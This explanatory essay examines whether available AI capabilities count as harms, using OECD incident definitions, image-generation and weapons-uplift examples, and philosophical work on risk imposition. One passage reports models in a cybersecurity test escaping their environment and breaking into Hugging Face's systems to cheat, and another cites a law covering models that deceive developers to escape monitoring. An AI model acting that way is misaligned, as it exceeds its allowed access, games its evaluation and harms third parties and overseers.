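# Harmful AI capabilities and actual incidents: what counts as harm

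## What is the difference between a harmful capability and a harmful incident?

An AI system has a harmful capability when it can do something that would hurt people or help someone hurt them. A harmful incident is an event in which someone is hurt. A system can have a harmful capability for years before anyone misuses it, and possibly no one ever will. A standing capability is a harmful capability that some people could use at will, whether or not anyone has.

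Developers already respond to capabilities as well as to incidents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several large AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. One could defend the companies' decision by arguing that the availability of a dangerous ability is already a harm, that making it available is a wrong of some other kind, or merely that its availability is good evidence of harm to come. Telling these defences apart takes some care with words like "harm", "risk" and "incident".

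### Two examples in four stages

An image tool that turns an ordinary photograph of anyone into a realistic sexual picture of that person has a harmful capability. So does a general model, the kind that answers questions and writes code, if it could help an attacker carry out a rare kind of attack that kills a great many people. For both, it helps to ask four questions separately: what the model can do, what a user can get from it once safeguards are in place, whether anyone tries to misuse it, and whether a victim comes to harm. Safeguards are measures such as refusals, filters and access limits that prevent harmful use of a capability.

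Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Current image tools can clearly produce highly realistic explicit pictures or video of a person from photographs. For general models, the evidence of harmful capabilities comes mainly from tests. In one test, a model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, though this is some way from carrying out an attack.

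Users may be able to get everything a model can do, or much less. Many image generators have filters against sexual pictures of real people, and users sometimes get around them. A "nudify" app has no such filter, because making these pictures is its purpose. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 recorded cases, classes such apps as "harm by design", where developer and user both intend the harm, and keeps "misuse" for cases where only the user does. For general image generators, much of the gap between what the model can do and what users can get comes from the developer's safeguards. That gap can disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone can then download a copy and remove the safeguards.

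To attempt misuse with the image tool, a person only has to upload a photograph. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. With the general model, an attempt would be a long project, most of it away from the computer. Carter Musheno writes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that AI can provide missing information and troubleshooting, but the attacker must find the materials and equipment elsewhere. Musheno cites two results suggesting that much of the work may remain even with AI's help. Non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did practical laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether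 they completed the stages involved. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

With the image tool, attempt and harm are very close together, because making the picture arguably already harms the person in it. Polling supports this, as people overwhelmingly regard merely generating such images as deeply harmful. By contrast, an attack carried out with the general model's help could fail at many points before it harms anyone.

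The four stages assume a human misuser, but an incident can happen without one, even during a test meant to measure a capability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. According to CSIS, no user had asked them to do this.

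People often describe abilities like these as available "on demand", meaning that they are cheap, take little skill and are open to many people. Skilled retouchers could fake sexual photographs long before AI, but the work was slow and there were few retouchers. Bengio and colleagues found that many of today's tools are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. The number of possible users matters even if nearly all of them are decent. If a million people can use a tool and one in ten thousand would use it to harm someone, a hundred people would misuse it.

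Some evidence suggests that availability in this sense matters separately from ability. Hoffmann notes that image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic content surged when nudify apps and video generators became more widely available online. The images also became more realistic over those years, so wider access probably doesn't fully explain the surge.

Anyone can open a chat window and use a general model, but nobody can get the other things needed to cause harm that way, so the same model may matter little to a novice and a good deal to a trained expert or a well-equipped organisation. Musheno counts a capability as dangerous once it substantially lowers one of the obstacles on a realistic route to harm. It is significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or lets people cause it faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with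 less chance of detection.

### Harm and risk

Philosophers commonly start with the counterfactual account of harm, which says that an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it. The size of the harm is how much better your life would have gone without the event. If a colleague circulates a fake picture of a woman and she loses her job over it, the colleague harms her, because she would have kept the job without the picture.

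The account does not specify what makes a life go worse. Suppose the picture circulates in a private chat, and the woman never hears of it or suffers any consequence. Her life goes no worse if only experiences count, but it does go worse if control over one's own sexual image also counts.

Judging harm by what would otherwise have happened also causes trouble when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose two classmates both want to make the picture, and each would have made it if the other had not. Whichever of them makes it leaves the victim no worse off than she would otherwise have been, which implausibly implies that he did not harm her. A developer uses the same reasoning when defending a release on the ground that other tools already do the same thing. That defense does not cover what Bengio and colleagues call "marginal risk", the extent to which a release raises risk beyond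 the level that existing models and other technologies already pose.

The same comparison can be applied to a capability that nobody uses. A woman has photographs online, and her neighbour has the image tool on his phone but never uses it on her or mentions it. Her life may match the life she would have had without the tool in every detail, except that something could have happened to her. This is a pure risk, meaning one that never turns into the harm it threatened and that the person exposed never learns of. On a plain reading of the counterfactual account, nobody has harmed her. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to hold either that being at risk is itself a way of being worse off, or that her complaint is about something other than harm.

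*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, uses the standard engineering definition of risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Expected harm, Σ pᵢhᵢ, turns this into a single number by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

Two AI systems can have the same expected harm but very different incident records. Suppose, using invented figures, that the image tool harms 20,000 people a year by one unit each, and that the general model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does 20 million units of harm. Each has an expected harm of 20,000 units a year. But the image tool produces thousands of incidents for the databases to collect, while the general model has about a 95% chance of going fifty years without one.

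Real probabilities are much harder to estimate. In OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé distinguish risk from uncertainty, where one cannot reliably estimate the likelihood of an event, its severity or both. They point out that we may know advanced systems can assist with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. Developers who set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory, have to do so without reliable estimates of this kind.

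### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has supplied the definitions that many researchers now use. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

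- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition with one change: it "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

Perset and Aranda offered these definitions as drafts, but the wording has lasted. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still gives them. *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, relies on the same distinction. There is no sign of a revision as of early December 2026.

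A standing capability probably counts as a hazard under this definition. The word "circumstance" is broad enough to include it, and Perset and Aranda expressly place AI-related risks under hazards. They add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and are not simply AI models in general. An image tool on a public website easily fits this description. In practice, the OECD monitor works from news articles, so it includes a capability only once journalists have written about it.

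Under the clause on rights, breaching a legal duty can count as a harm, so an event can be an incident even if it leaves nobody worse off on the counterfactual account. A legislature can therefore change which events count as incidents. If it bans offering the image tool in order to protect people's fundamental rights, then offering the tool could itself be an incident, even before anyone has uploaded a photograph.

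A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as when a student uploads a classmate's photograph and a filter blocks the request. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) records that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, counts them as incidents because its editors include any alleged "near harm event". Laws differ too. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act bases its definition of "serious incident" primarily on realised harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even when nobody gets hurt, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues still consider the boundary between a near miss and an incident an open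 problem. However broadly it is defined, though, a near miss is an event that happened, so an image tool that nobody has tried to misuse has not produced one.

Harm can also occur without an incident. Hoffmann gives the example of overreliance on AI in education, whose effects rarely show up as separate events that a database could list. If women post fewer photographs because image tools exist, they too are harmed without a separate event to list.

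Perset and Aranda use "harm" to cover both potential and actual harm, so an available capability is a harm by definition. This usage may be convenient for sorting reports, but it doesn't help us decide whether the woman with the quiet neighbour has anything to complain about.

### What "availability is a harm" can mean

Someone who calls the availability of a harmful capability a harm in itself could be making any of five claims:

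1. The risk itself leaves people worse off, even if it never turns into an injury.
2. Creating the risk wrongs people, even if it leaves nobody worse off. The objection here is to risk imposition, an act that raises the probability that someone else will be harmed.
3. The capability makes people less free, because it subjects them to a power that others hold and that they do not control. Philosophers call this domination, and it does not depend on anyone's using the power.
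4. Knowledge of the capability causes harm. People are afraid, take their photographs down or pay for precautions. These are downstream effects, distinct from the risk.
5. Availability is evidence of harm to come, and "harm" is shorthand for that forecast.

Each of these can be true when the others are false. A drunk driver who gets home without meeting another car has done wrong, but many people would say he left no one worse off. If the neighbour is so scrupulous that he would almost certainly never use the image tool, the woman faces almost no risk, but someone who cares about domination will say she still depends on his goodwill. A rumour about an image tool can frighten a whole school even if no tool exists. A developer may keep a dangerous model secure enough that it endangers nobody, but its existence is still good evidence that less careful competitors will have one like it within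 a year or two.

The claims also depend on different facts. A long record without incidents is some evidence against the forecast, but little evidence that people are free of domination. Better filters on the general model reduce the risk of an attack, but it is less clear that they make anyone freer if the company can switch them off whenever it likes. Keeping a capability secret prevents the fear and the precautions, but leaves people as exposed as before.

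## Is being exposed to a risk already a harm?

To find out whether a risk is itself a harm, we need a case in which nothing else goes wrong for the person exposed. *But You Could Have Hurt Me!* (Bowen, 2022) describes one called Roulette. Shooter enters the room where her housemate, Target, is asleep, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, Shooter never plays again, and Target never finds out.

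If Shooter had confessed at breakfast, Target might have been terrified, bought a lock for her door, slept at friends' houses or moved out. Any of these would have left her worse off, but only because she learned about the risk, and a false confession would have done the same damage. If Shooter stays silent, the only possible harm left is the one-in-six chance of death itself. Target's life then seems to go just as it would have if Shooter had left her alone, yet almost everyone thinks Shooter did something seriously wrong.

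One explanation is that the risk itself harmed Target. This would be convenient because, as Bowen points out, moral and legal theories already rely heavily on harm. John Stuart Mill thought society could restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Many theorists measure the strength of a right by how much violating it would harm its holder, and most think that the force you may use to defend someone depends on the harm you avert. If risks are harms, these views apply to Roulette unchanged.

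Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates the claim that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being from the claim that risks have harmful consequences for the people who bear them. Only the first claim could explain a harm in Roulette, where the risk has no consequences for Target. Defenders of that claim therefore have to say what she loses while she sleeps. They have proposed the satisfaction of a preference, a safe option, her security and her dignity.

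### Unwanted risks

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, appeals to preferences. People would rather not be at risk of injury. If it is bad for you when your preferences go unsatisfied, then Shooter made Target worse off, whether or not Target ever hears about it. (Anyone who thinks that only experiences make a life better or worse will reject this at once.)

Critics have asked which preferences count. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects to counting the ones people actually have, because people can prefer almost anything, and a thrill-seeker who likes danger would then suffer no harm from it. People also want things that are bad for them, like a slice of cherry pie when they have an allergy they don't know about. If we instead count the preferences people would have if they knew all the facts, they seem to have no reason to object to risk itself. If Target knew the gun would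 not fire, she would have no reason to mind Shooter's pulling the trigger, and if she knew it would fire, she would object to being shot rather than to the risk.

Bowen rejects the preference account but thinks it can survive this dilemma. If well-being consists in getting what you want, we should expect the same risk to be bad for one person and not for another. The pie may also be good for the allergic diner in one respect, because she wants it, and bad for her overall, because it frustrates many of her other desires. Informed preferences can still be preferences about risk, because the information need not include the outcome. If the allergy causes a reaction only half the time, the diner can know this without knowing whether tonight's slice will make her ill.

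Bowen's own objection is that we want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid injuries. Suppose Dan wants it to snow so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes. The snow doesn't seem to have done Dan any good, although he got what he wanted. If satisfying such desires made life better, getting an apple with a ladder would be better than picking one within reach, because you would also satisfy a desire for the ladder. Target's desire not to be at risk looks like Dan's desire for snow. She wants to avoid the risk because she doesn't want to be shot, and nobody shot her.

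Bowen tests whether someone could want to avoid risk for its own sake by imagining Bloggs, who will be compensated so fully for an injury, including any anxiety, that she doesn't mind whether it happens. If Bloggs still objects to the risk of that injury, it is hard to see what bothers her. This seems fairly persuasive for physical injuries. Even if some people do want to avoid risk for its own sake, a risk would harm only those people, yet what Shooter did is just as serious if Target merely wants to stay alive.

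Zhou defended the preference account in *Undesirably risky affairs* (2024), but called it widely unpopular and said the dominant view is that people exposed to risks suffer no harm.

### Lost options and dependence on luck

John Oberdiek, in a 2012 article and in the 2017 book *Imposing Risk*, holds that risks take away safe options. Suppose someone hides a trap on a path you could take, but you happen to go another way and never learn about it. You had one safe route fewer than you thought, and with enough traps you would have nowhere safe to step. Oberdiek follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of acceptable options. If autonomy is part of well-being, laying the trap can harm you even if you never notice.

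This is plausible for traps, but much less so for Roulette. Target was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. A bullet would have ended all her future choices, but Shooter only risked that, and her choices the next day are as free as they were before.

Also, some people have no autonomy to lose, such as babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines someone firing a gun at a person in a coma. The shot takes away none of the patient's options, but it would be strange to conclude that it matters less. Placani adds that lost options are the wrong thing to complain about even when the victim is awake. If a bullet whizzes past your head, you lose the option of stepping to the left, but you would object that someone tried to kill you.

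Some philosophers would not accept the verdict about the trap. On Serena Olsaretti's view of autonomy, as Bowen develops it, whether a choice is autonomous depends on why you made it. If you took the other path because you liked it, and not because it was the only acceptable one, your choice was autonomous despite the trap. Someone with dozens of other good paths may also still have an adequate range of options. So the autonomy account probably explains what is bad about some risks to adults who are making choices, but it can't explain what is bad about risk in general.

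In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person in a riskier way is worse, other things equal, partly because it undermines the victim's security more seriously. Bowen quotes Lazar's claim that people harm us when they avoidably make us depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. You have less control over your life when it depends more on luck. This explanation fits Roulette better than the one based on lost options, since Target woke up alive only because of where the cylinder stopped.

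But it isn't obvious what Target loses by depending on luck. To have peace of mind and be able to plan, she only needed to believe she was safe, and she did. If she loses control over her life, then this is the autonomy account again, and it faces the same objection about babies. Lazar also holds that other people's goodwill towards you makes you better off in itself. Bowen doubts this unless you have a valuable relationship with them. Target may have lost something here, since a housemate who would do this to her is not a good friend. But this would imply that a stranger who played the same game through her window would not have harmed her.

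### Dignity

Placani defends a narrower claim, about risks that one person imposes on another without consent and in order to cause harm. She argues that imposing such a risk treats the other person as a target, and so sets back their interest in being treated as a moral equal. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks her view and she doesn't go through with the murder. Placani thinks the mother has still been made worse off.

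She contrasts this with the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting, and who would be devastated if anyone got hurt. He intends the risk but not the harm, so her argument doesn't cover him. It is unclear whether it covers Bowen's Shooter, because someone who plays for the thrill and hopes to hear a click seems more like the organiser than the daughter. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage people's dignity, but does not try to settle which ones do.

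The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd thinks it is circular to call a risk a wrong, because to risk is already to risk a wrong, and Placani thinks the same objection applies to harm. If a risk is a chance of harm, and being at risk is itself a harm, then we are using harm to explain harm. This might also lead to a regress, in which a broken leg counts as the broken leg plus an endless series of growing risks of a broken leg. Placani replies that the insult of being made a target and the injury that may follow are two different harms. This seems to deal with the circularity, because we can say what the insult is without mentioning the probability of injury.

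Perry denies that risk is a harm because he counts only setbacks to core interests as harms, and these include interests in life, health, dignity and freedom of movement. He thinks people also have an interest in not being put at risk, but that it derives from their interest in not being injured, much as a skier's desire for snow derives from the desire to ski. Placani objects that Perry simply assumes that risks set back no core interest. She points out that his own list includes dignity, which she says is set back when someone tries to kill you. But Perry could accept that the insult to the victim's dignity is a harm and still deny that the risk is.

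An imagined case in Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* separates the insult from the risk. Beth wants to kill Adam, who is unaware of her. She loads a blank into a revolver, believing it is a bullet, then aims at him and pulls the trigger. Adam was never in danger, but Beth insults him exactly as much as she would have with a live round. If the insult is what harms Adam, it harms him whether or not he is at risk.

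Bowen also thinks the dignity account reverses the explanation. Exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. A tree that the wind blows onto you can also harm you just as much as one that somebody drops on you. But a tree can't disrespect anyone, so on the dignity account the danger of a falling tree would harm you only if a person had put you in that danger.

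### Can a probability set back anyone's interests?

Rowe has a more general objection, which depends on what risks are. If they are degrees of belief, the risk to Adam is Beth's belief that there is a one-in-six chance her gun will fire a bullet. That is a fact about Beth's mind, and it is hard to see how it could set back any interest of Adam's. Rowe thinks this is a problem for Oberdiek, who assesses risks from the point of view of a reasonable person with the available evidence.

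Finkelstein treats risks as objective relative frequencies, so a 10% risk of a heart attack means that 10% of people relevantly like you have one. Against this view, Rowe describes a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a gun that points at Adam and fires if ball 13 comes out. Suppose Beth switches the machine on and another ball comes out. If the risk harmed Adam, it can't have done so before Beth switched the machine on, when there was no risk yet, or after the ball came out, when nothing was left to chance.

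The remaining possibility is that the risk harmed Adam while the balls were tumbling. But a perfect predictor who knew all the causes at work could see that ball 13 would not come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would not pay anything to stop the machine. If the risk itself were harming Adam, removing it would be worth paying something.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that we should instead understand objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. A risk in this sense depends on facts about the world, as temperature does. Hot weather can make it unsafe for you to go running even if you haven't looked at a thermometer, and a risk could likewise set back your interest in safety without your knowledge. If anyone, including the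 predictor, can be certain that ball 13 will not come out, then the objective probability that it will is zero. In that case Adam was at no risk, which explains why removing the "risk" is worth nothing.

This answers Rowe, but it also means that the more an ideal reasoner could know, the fewer risks there are. Once the cylinder of Shooter's revolver has stopped, such a reasoner could presumably know which chamber holds the bullet. If so, Target was in no danger when Shooter pulled the trigger, and it is hard to say that the risk harmed her then. We could restrict what the reasoner knows so that Target's one-in-six chance returns, but we would need a reason for choosing that restriction, and the risk would start to look like a fact about somebody's evidence again.

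### Two people and the same electric shock

Bowen also argues against every account on which risk is a harm. Suppose someone exposes two people to a risk of the same electric shock. Vera has a 0.5 chance of receiving it, and Will has a 0.25 chance. If risks are harms, then presumably greater risks are greater harms, so Vera suffers more harm than Will if neither of them gets the shock. If both get it, Vera would still have suffered more harm in total, because she faced the greater risk of the same shock. That is hard to believe.

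Suppose the shock is a harm of 100, and the harm of being at risk is the probability of the shock multiplied by 100. The risk then harms Vera by 50 and Will by 25. If both receive the shock, their total harms are 150 and 125.

If we ask which of the two came off worse, taking both the shocks and the risks into account, the natural answer is still that neither did. This suggests that we don't judge them equal only because we forget about the risks. Similarly, if lightning strikes two people, we don't think it did more harm to the one who had been more likely to be struck.

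Finkelstein and Placani both accept that victims like these suffer equally, and both reply that the injury absorbs the harm of having been at risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed, which becomes part of the plant that grows from it and isn't counted separately. On this view, the harm of being at risk counts separately only if the shock never comes. If the shock does come, the total harm to each victim is 100. The view runs into a problem when we ask how much difference the shock made.

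| | Vera (probability 0.5) | Will (probability 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if there is a shock, with the risk added | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if there is a shock, with the risk absorbed | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with the risk absorbed | 50 | 75 |

With absorption, the same shock makes Vera worse off by 50 and Will by 75. Bowen finds this at least as implausible as the original problem, and can't see why the harm of being at risk should last only when the injury doesn't happen.

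Defenders of absorption could say that the shock does 100 units of harm to both, but that the risk had already done part of the damage. This would resemble the case of the two classmates, where whoever makes the picture pre-empts the other. But they would still need to explain why a risk would pre-empt part of an injury.

Finkelstein could answer that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries, so the preference about risk stops mattering once the injury has happened. This answer is natural, but it concedes Bowen's point about derivative desires. If the preference doesn't matter for its own sake, leaving it unsatisfied is no harm when no injury occurs.

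Placani could say that there is only one insult, which the injury completes. Bowen replies that a greater risk is plausibly a greater insult, and that the insult is equally bad whether or not the shock follows, so Vera's total is again higher. But someone who tries to hurt you by a method that works half the time doesn't obviously hold you in more contempt than someone whose method works a quarter of the time. If the insult doesn't grow with the probability, then Vera and Will suffer the same insult and the same shock, and their totals match. In that case, though, the harm comes from the aim rather than the risk, as Rowe's case of the blank suggested.

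The size of a risk can still matter morally. Bowen accepts that Vera suffered the greater wrong, though not the greater harm. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and that this is plausible whatever makes the thing wrong. If so, we can condemn Shooter without claiming that Target suffered a special harm, perhaps by saying that people have rights against risk.

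### The image tool and the general model

The woman whose neighbour has an image tool on his phone and never uses it on her would presumably prefer that he didn't have it. If that is because she doesn't want him to make the picture, her preference is like Dan's desire for snow, and he never made the picture. She might also object to his being able to make it at all, however unlikely he is to do so. That objection doesn't depend on the probability, so it seems to be about his power over her rather than risk.

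The hidden trap fits her case better, because she might well choose to post holiday photographs, and image tools may have made that less safe without her knowing. But a trap closes on anyone who steps on it, whereas the neighbour would have to decide to use the tool. An ideal reasoner might know that the neighbour never will, and in that case, on Stefánsson's definition, the neighbour never put her at risk.

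If risks are frequencies, the size of the risk depends on whom we compare him with. To reuse an invented figure, one in ten thousand of all users of such a tool might misuse it, but the proportion could be far lower among people as scrupulous as he is. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that regulators should stop relying on risk in the frequency sense altogether, because the practice has no normative basis.

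Placani's argument doesn't apply to the neighbour, who intends nothing, but it seems to apply to a student who uploads a classmate's photograph and gets no picture because a filter blocks the request. He has done to his classmate roughly what the daughter did to her mother. If Placani is right, the student has already harmed his classmate, though most people would call this a near miss.

The argument is harder to extend to developers. The maker of a "nudify" app intends users to make these pictures, but Placani's examples all involve an attack on a particular person. Most AI developers do not intend the harm. A company that releases a general model wants people to use it for code and questions, and may spend a good deal of money on preventing attacks. At worst it is reckless or negligent, and Placani leaves those cases open. Lazar's appeal to luck would cover the company, since you can make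 other people depend on luck without intending to harm them, but it is hard to say, on his account, what those people lose.

Counting exposure as a harm makes a large practical difference. In the invented figures from earlier, the general model has an expected harm of 20,000 units a year. If we measure exposure as we did for Vera and Will, the people at risk suffer 20,000 units of actual harm in every year without an attack, or a million units over fifty such years. But the expected harm already includes the chance of an attack, so a regulator who added the two figures would count the same possible attack twice, unless being at risk harms people in some way besides the chance of being hurt.

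## Can it be wrong to make a dangerous tool available if nobody misuses it?

If a guest reads your diary while you are out, he wrongs you even if you never find out and your life goes on as before, because you had a right that he not read it. Thomson (1990) makes the same point in *The Realm of Rights* about trespass, which you may also never discover.

If people also have a right that others not put them at risk, then Shooter wronged Target in Roulette whether or not she harmed Target. A company could likewise wrong people by supplying a dangerous tool that nobody misuses. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, John Oberdiek thinks that someone nearly hit by a drunk driver can truthfully say the driver wronged her, even if she was neither injured nor upset. Oberdiek claims only that imposing a risk is wrong other things being equal, and allows that people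 can often justify it.

### A right against risk

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) argues that we have a right not to be put at risk by others. The obvious objection is that almost everything we do puts other people at some risk. Driving to the shops carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, so a strict right against risk would forbid driving. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) calls this the problem of paralysis.

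McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Suppose that while you are on holiday, your neighbour will die without a little of a drug you own. He may take it, but he still infringes your property right, which is why he owes you compensation. If you needed the drug to survive, he would not be allowed to take it. McCarthy follows Thomson in thinking that people may infringe a right when the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it.

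He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. Careful driving imposes such small burdens that ordinary convenience justifies it. Speeding needs a stronger justification, such as a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

Thomson doubts that people have a right against risk. In one example, a landowner throws a log onto the highway, and a man who walks that way every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. The landowner still acted wrongly. But if he infringed the walker's right against risk, he presumably also infringed the right of a man who was in Hong Kong that day, since that man could have flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would rather not say the landowner infringed the rights of everyone who could possibly have got there. She also thinks there is no such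 thing as the size of the risk to the walker, since he might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck.

McCarthy can answer the point about size, because expected harm takes all the possible injuries into account. In reply to the case of the man in Hong Kong, he accepts that some infringements are trivial and need hardly any justification. He argues that it would be worse to limit the right to high risks. Suppose someone can dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, polluting the river infringes nobody's rights, even though we should expect one death from the river and only 0.00001 from the pond.

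The example of the man in Hong Kong also seems less far-fetched when the dangerous object is online. A log endangers only people who come down the road, but a user of an image tool can target anyone with a photograph on the internet.

Thomson agrees that it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, but only because it imposes a high risk of harm without justification. On her view, the shooter does not infringe any claim the target has. McCarthy thinks that a right against being put at risk explains more, such as why the target's consent would matter and why someone could use proportionate force to stop the shooter. If Thomson is right, releasing a dangerous tool can still be wrong, but it is harder to say that it wrongs the people it exposes to risk.

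They also differ over how much an act's actual consequences matter in judging it. In an earlier essay, "Imposing Risks" (1986), Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, although it was permissible to turn on the stove. McCarthy reports that she cautiously suggested it was hard to see what was wrong with judging acts by their actual consequences. He judges them by their expected consequences.

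It seems better to judge the release of a dangerous tool by the evidence available at the time, because the developer has to decide before anyone knows what users will do with it. If only actual consequences mattered, neither Shooter nor a supplier whose tool nobody misused would have done anything wrong. We might still judge what the developer owes people afterwards by what happened to them.

### Compensation, totals and individual complaints

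McCarthy admits that he can't say exactly how much good it takes to justify a risk. One alternative is to let people impose any risk, provided that they compensate anyone they injure. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considers a general rule of this kind for acts that infringe people's rights. He argues that it is unfair because it gives the injurer all the benefit of the exchange, when a victim who could refuse might have bargained for a share. He also objects that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that the injurer may not be able to pay for the others.

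One of Nozick's objections is about fear. Suppose someone tells you he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month in dread, even if you think $2,000 makes up for a broken arm. He could pay his victims extra for their dread, but nobody would pay the equally frightened people he never attacked. Nozick concludes that we can have reason to prohibit an act because of the effects of generally allowing it, and not only because of the effects of each particular act.

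He adds that people may fear humiliation and disgrace even when they know they will be compensated, which fits the image tool well. For the general model, inability to pay is the bigger problem, because no company could compensate the victims of an attack that killed a great many people. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks that compensating people for every infringement and setting a threshold of acceptable risk both face serious practical problems. He thinks the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless there is an adequate account of the threshold.

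We could instead allow a risk whenever the total expected benefits exceed the total expected harms. This rule easily permits driving, but the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that it lets a large enough advantage to one person justify any disadvantage to another. The rule also doesn't distinguish between taking a risk for your own benefit and making someone else take it for your benefit. If enough people found the image tool amusing, their amusement could justify any amount of harm to its victims.

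Contractualists try to avoid this by comparing people's complaints one at a time. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is justifiable to each person, and many small complaints can't together outweigh a large one. This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should then consider each person's prospects before the outcome (ex ante) rather than their complaints after it (ex post).

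In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the risky vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million.

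On the ex post test, we should choose the safe vaccine. We should expect about 1,000 children to die from the risky one, and at least one almost certainly will. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg.

Rüger finds Frick's argument very seductive but rejects it, partly because of a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them bulletproof. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to save that person. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on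 Frick's test you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. It is hard to believe that being unable to see into the boxes could change what you should do.

The ex post test has problems too. It seems to rule out driving, because with enough drivers somebody will almost certainly die, and that person's complaint is much stronger than anyone's complaint about having to stay at home. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

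### Risks that depend on someone else's choice

After Shooter pulls the trigger, the outcome depends only on chance, but a company that supplies an image tool harms nobody unless a user decides to make a picture. One could therefore argue that the user, not the company, is responsible for the picture. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that another person's free and deliberate act normally breaks the causal chain between your act and the harm. This is often plausible. When someone commits a stabbing with a kitchen knife, we don't blame the shop that sold it, and we would have very little freedom if we had to answer for everything other people might do with our help.

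Thomson disagrees about causation. In her example, someone says "Hot enough for you?" on a blistering day, and the listener flies into a rage and shoots the mailman in the foot. She thinks the speaker and the listener both caused the injury, but the speaker was not at fault. Similarly, if you pour poison into a lake one day and someone else adds more the next, and only the total is enough to kill the fish, she thinks each of you killed them.

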